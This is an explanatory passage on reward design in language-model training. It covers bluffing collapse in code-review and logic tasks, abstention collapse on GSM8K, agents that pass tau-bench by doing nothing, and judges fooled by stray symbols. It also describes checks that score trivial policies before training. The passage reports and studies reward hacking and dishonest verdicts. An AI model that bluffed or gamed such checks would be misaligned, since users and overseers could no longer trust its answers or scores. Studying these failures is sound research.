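| Code, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 0.735 | 0.95 | 2.00 |
| Code, Phi-3.5-mini | 0.708 | 0.95 | 2.00 |
| Abstention, GSM8K | 0.701 | 0.78 | 0.94 |

No run with a ratio above 1 ended in collapse. Many of these figures come from a single run, and the models were small, with 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters.

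Unchecked rewards can sometimes be avoided. In the logic task, a program can check evidence for either verdict. When Bottman and Oblomkov rewarded only valid evidence, the models gave the honest verdict 90% to 99.5% of the time throughout training.

### How improving skill can rescue honesty

The table's ratios use the success rate before training, but training raises that rate because a checker rewards only valid attempts. When the ratio starts below 1, bluffs earn more than attempts, so attempts become rarer even as they become more reliable. Honesty recovers if the success rate passes b/r before the attempts run out, which is the race in the paper's title.

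Four logic runs recovered from a starting ratio of 0.95. Their share of valid attempts rose from 77% to 86% or 87%, which raised the ratio to about 1.06. One of the two runs that started at 0.93 recovered, and none that started at 0.80 did.

Bottman and Oblomkov use a control with random rewards, which they call the lottery, to test whether improvement in the model's attempts causes the recovery. Valid and invalid attempts have the same chance of a reward, so training does not favour valid ones. They ran nine matched pairs of lottery and checker runs below the threshold. All nine lottery runs collapsed, while five of the checker runs survived and two were undecided. At a ratio of 0.95, the share of valid attempts rose by 12 percentage points over training. The model's avoidance of hard items explained only about 1 of those points, so most of the gain came from better attempts.

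Before running a harder case, the researchers also predicted its outcome with a simple model of the race, fitted to other runs. The model gave each run with a checker a 4% to 13% chance of recovering within 160 steps at a ratio of 0.92. It also predicted that every lottery run would collapse and that the runs with a checker would stay above them. None of the three runs with a checker recovered, but they ended with 20% to 47% honest verdicts, compared with at most 0.2% for the lottery runs.

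The collapsed models still had information about the right verdict, so a loss of that information doesn't explain their bluffs. A linear probe fitted to the model's activations before training still told the two kinds of logic puzzle apart in all ten collapsed models it was tried on, with an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.99.

### Paying too little and paying too much

The comparison of pr with b covers only the buggy functions. On correct functions, "correct" is the right verdict, and rewarding it there also makes the model more likely to give that verdict on buggy ones. Bottman and Oblomkov write the strength of this effect as κ, and show that to a first approximation a training step increases honesty only if

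p̃r/b > 1 + κ

where p̃ is the success rate weighted toward functions on which the model still gives both verdicts. As the model learns the right verdict for correct functions, κ shrinks.

In the code experiments, this higher bar started at the equivalent of a ratio of about 2.1. Runs with ratios between 1 and 2.1 should therefore get worse before they get better. At 1.25, the share of buggy functions that the Qwen model called buggy fell from 66% to 0%, then rose to 39% by step 100. Training on buggy functions alone prevented this dip, but within 30 steps the model was calling every correct function buggy.

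A very high reward for counterexamples causes a milder version of the same problem. The two code models recognized 79% and 78% of correct functions at a ratio of 2, but only 45% and 52% at a ratio of 3, because the higher reward also pushed them to answer "buggy" for functions without bugs.

### The abstention test and a training schedule

In the GSM8K test, the model gets the certain reward for saying "I don't know" instead of for bluffing, so collapse means declining problems it can solve. Adding λ to each ternary reward gives 1 + λ for a correct answer, λ for an abstention and 0 for an error. The ratio pr/b is then p(1 + λ)/λ, which is above 1 exactly when p is above the confidence threshold, λ/(1 + λ).

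The run with 1.25 times the critical penalty, which kept answering as its accuracy rose, started at a ratio of 0.94. Abstaining on hard problems wasn't the only reason accuracy rose, since accuracy on answered problems also rose, from just over 70% to 79%, at a quarter of the critical penalty, where the model almost never abstained. The few abstentions in the 1.25 run were fairly well placed. The model abstained on 11% of the problems it had solved in at most five of eight attempts before training, and on 1% of the others. Bottman and Oblomkov didn't run a lottery for abstention, so the evidence that checking rescued the model is weaker here than in the logic experiments.

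The race suggests that a developer could reach a target ratio r/b that is too low at the start by training in two stages. The developer first trains the model with a checker and a generous reward for valid attempts, which raises the success rate. Once the success rate times the target r/b is above 1, the developer cuts the reward to bring the ratio down to the target.

On the three-level logic puzzles, preparatory training raised the success rate from 66% to 77%. The researchers then set r/b to 1.39, which gives a ratio of 0.92 for the original model and 1.07 for the prepared one. In three runs, the prepared model's rate of honest verdicts stayed at or above 67%. The original model's rate fell to between 4% and 15% and ended between 20% and 47%. On the two-level puzzles, the rate stayed at or above 89% after the cut in a single run with the schedule.

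For abstention, the equivalent schedule would start with a small error penalty and increase it once the model's accuracy exceeds the new threshold. This might prevent a model from giving up too early, but Bottman and Oblomkov tested the schedule only on logic puzzles. The schedule could also permanently remove abstention, as a first stage with only binary rewards did in the *KARL* experiments.

### Rewards for saying or doing nothing

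Under other rewards, the easy way to score is to avoid giving an answer. In the ICML workshop paper *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on yes-or-no legal questions with a reward that counted citations, legal terms and length but ignored whether the answer was right. Accuracy on 320 test questions fell from 50.0% to 7.2%, because the share of responses with a final answer in the required format fell from 90.0% to 10.9%.

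Sahoo and Shenk prove that, under some simplifying assumptions, never giving an answer is the best policy for such a reward. But their experiment doesn't show that the model learned to avoid answering. Responses were limited to 256 tokens, the prompt asked for the answer at the end, and the reward kept rising with length past that limit. Responses averaged 250 tokens in the second half of training, so many may have reached the limit before giving an answer. Testing the trained model with a higher limit would help distinguish these explanations.

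Some agent benchmarks credit an agent for doing nothing. In τ-bench, an agent handles customer requests by changing a database, and some requests are deliberately impossible, such as changing a non-refundable ticket. The benchmark counts these tasks as passed if the database stays unchanged. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, found that an agent that returns empty responses passes 38% of the airline tasks, while an agent based on GPT-4o passes 35%. Printing the entire database raises the score to 40%, because a few tasks only require certain text to appear in the response.

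Stronger models also fell below this baseline. On 50 airline tasks, *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) reports scores of 54% for Claude Opus 4.1, 30% for GPT-5 at medium reasoning effort and 20% for o3. A newer version of the benchmark, tau2-bench, still includes many tasks where refusing is right. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) identifies these as the tasks where scoring an agent's final result and scoring its behavior give different verdicts.

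Used as a training reward, the airline benchmark would create the same incentive as a mixture with too many unanswerable questions. Suppose an agent can't tell which tasks are impossible and fails them whenever it acts. Doing nothing earns 0.38 on average, and acting earns 0.62c, where c is its success rate on the possible tasks. The agent earns more by doing nothing unless c is above about 61%.

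### Why a widely accepted response is hard to suppress

An empty response passes every impossible task, and "correct" earns the same reward for every function. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, studied why such widely accepted responses survive training. When a checker rejects a response on one question, the update also makes that response less likely on other questions, because the same model weights produce the answers to all of them. Rejections on other questions therefore make a wrong response less likely if the checker accepts it on only a few, but a response accepted on every question is never rejected.

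To test this, the researchers trained a very small model, with about 100,000 parameters, on 64 single-digit multiplication problems. The checker always accepted the right answer and one wrong answer to each problem, but the researchers varied how many problems shared the same wrong answer. Before training, about 12.8% of rewarded responses were wrong. After training, this share fell to 2.5% when each wrong answer was accepted for only one problem, and rose to 16.0% when the same wrong answer was accepted for all 64.

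The second figure varied widely between runs, so on its own it is weak evidence of an increase. With GRPO, however, the share rose by 66 points when the same wrong answer was accepted for every problem. When each problem had its own copy of the model, the result no longer depended on whether the problems shared a wrong answer. The learning rate also affected whether training increased or reduced the wrong responses. Nobody has tested the effect in a full-sized language model.

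Li and colleagues also compared two repairs to a checker, each of which removed the same number of errors. Removing the one wrong answer shared by all problems led to higher accuracy than removing the wrong answers specific to each problem, by 8 points at one learning rate and 38 at a higher one. The checker's reward stayed above 97% in every case, so it did not reveal the difference.

These results fit the earlier explanation of why a binary reward removes abstention but leaves errors, since the checker rejects "I don't know" on every question. Wrong answers share the decision to answer, which a binary reward never scores below abstaining.

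### Scoring trivial policies before training

A developer can find many of these problems without training anything, by running a few trivial policies through the reward function, such as always giving a best guess, always abstaining, doing nothing, or giving the same reply to every question. Zhu and colleagues' checklist for benchmark developers similarly includes comparisons with baselines. If a trivial policy scores at least as well as the behavior the developer wants, the reward needs changing.

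The table applies this check to rewards discussed so far. The code-review rows assume that half the functions are buggy and that the honest policy always identifies them but finds a valid counterexample only 73.5% of the time.

| Reward | Trivial policy | Its score | Comparison policy | Its score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary, 100-question example | Answer everything | 69 | Answer if the chance is at least 50% | 67 |
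| Error penalty of 3, same example | Abstain on everything | 0 | Answer the 60 easiest questions | 48 |
| Code review, pr/b = 0.8 | Always "correct" | 0.30 | Honest verdicts | 0.27 |
| Code review, pr/b = 2 | Always "correct" | 0.30 | Honest verdicts | 0.45 |
| τ-bench, airline tasks | Do nothing | 38% | GPT-4o agent | 35% |

A short answer would have been a revealing test of the legal reward. Sahoo and Shenk calculate that a bare "Answer: Yes" scores about −1.1, whereas the long responses late in training averaged about 1.0. A short correct answer would need a correctness bonus of more than 2 points to score as well as the long ones.

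The developer should also compare trivial policies with the untrained model, because training starts from that model. If abstaining on everything would score higher than the untrained model, the reward could cause abstention collapse.

A reward can pass the check and still be unsafe. In the code task at a ratio of 3, honest verdicts earn 0.60 on average and always claiming a bug earns 0.45, yet both models came to call about half of the correct functions buggy. The check also covers only the policies a developer thinks to try. When a language model is the judge, Li and colleagues cite evidence that stray symbols or a generic opening line can be enough to pass, so these belong on the list of constant replies. Copying part of the prompt is also easy to test. In the train task, a script that copied the names of the eastbound trains would have passed the ordinary check before training began.
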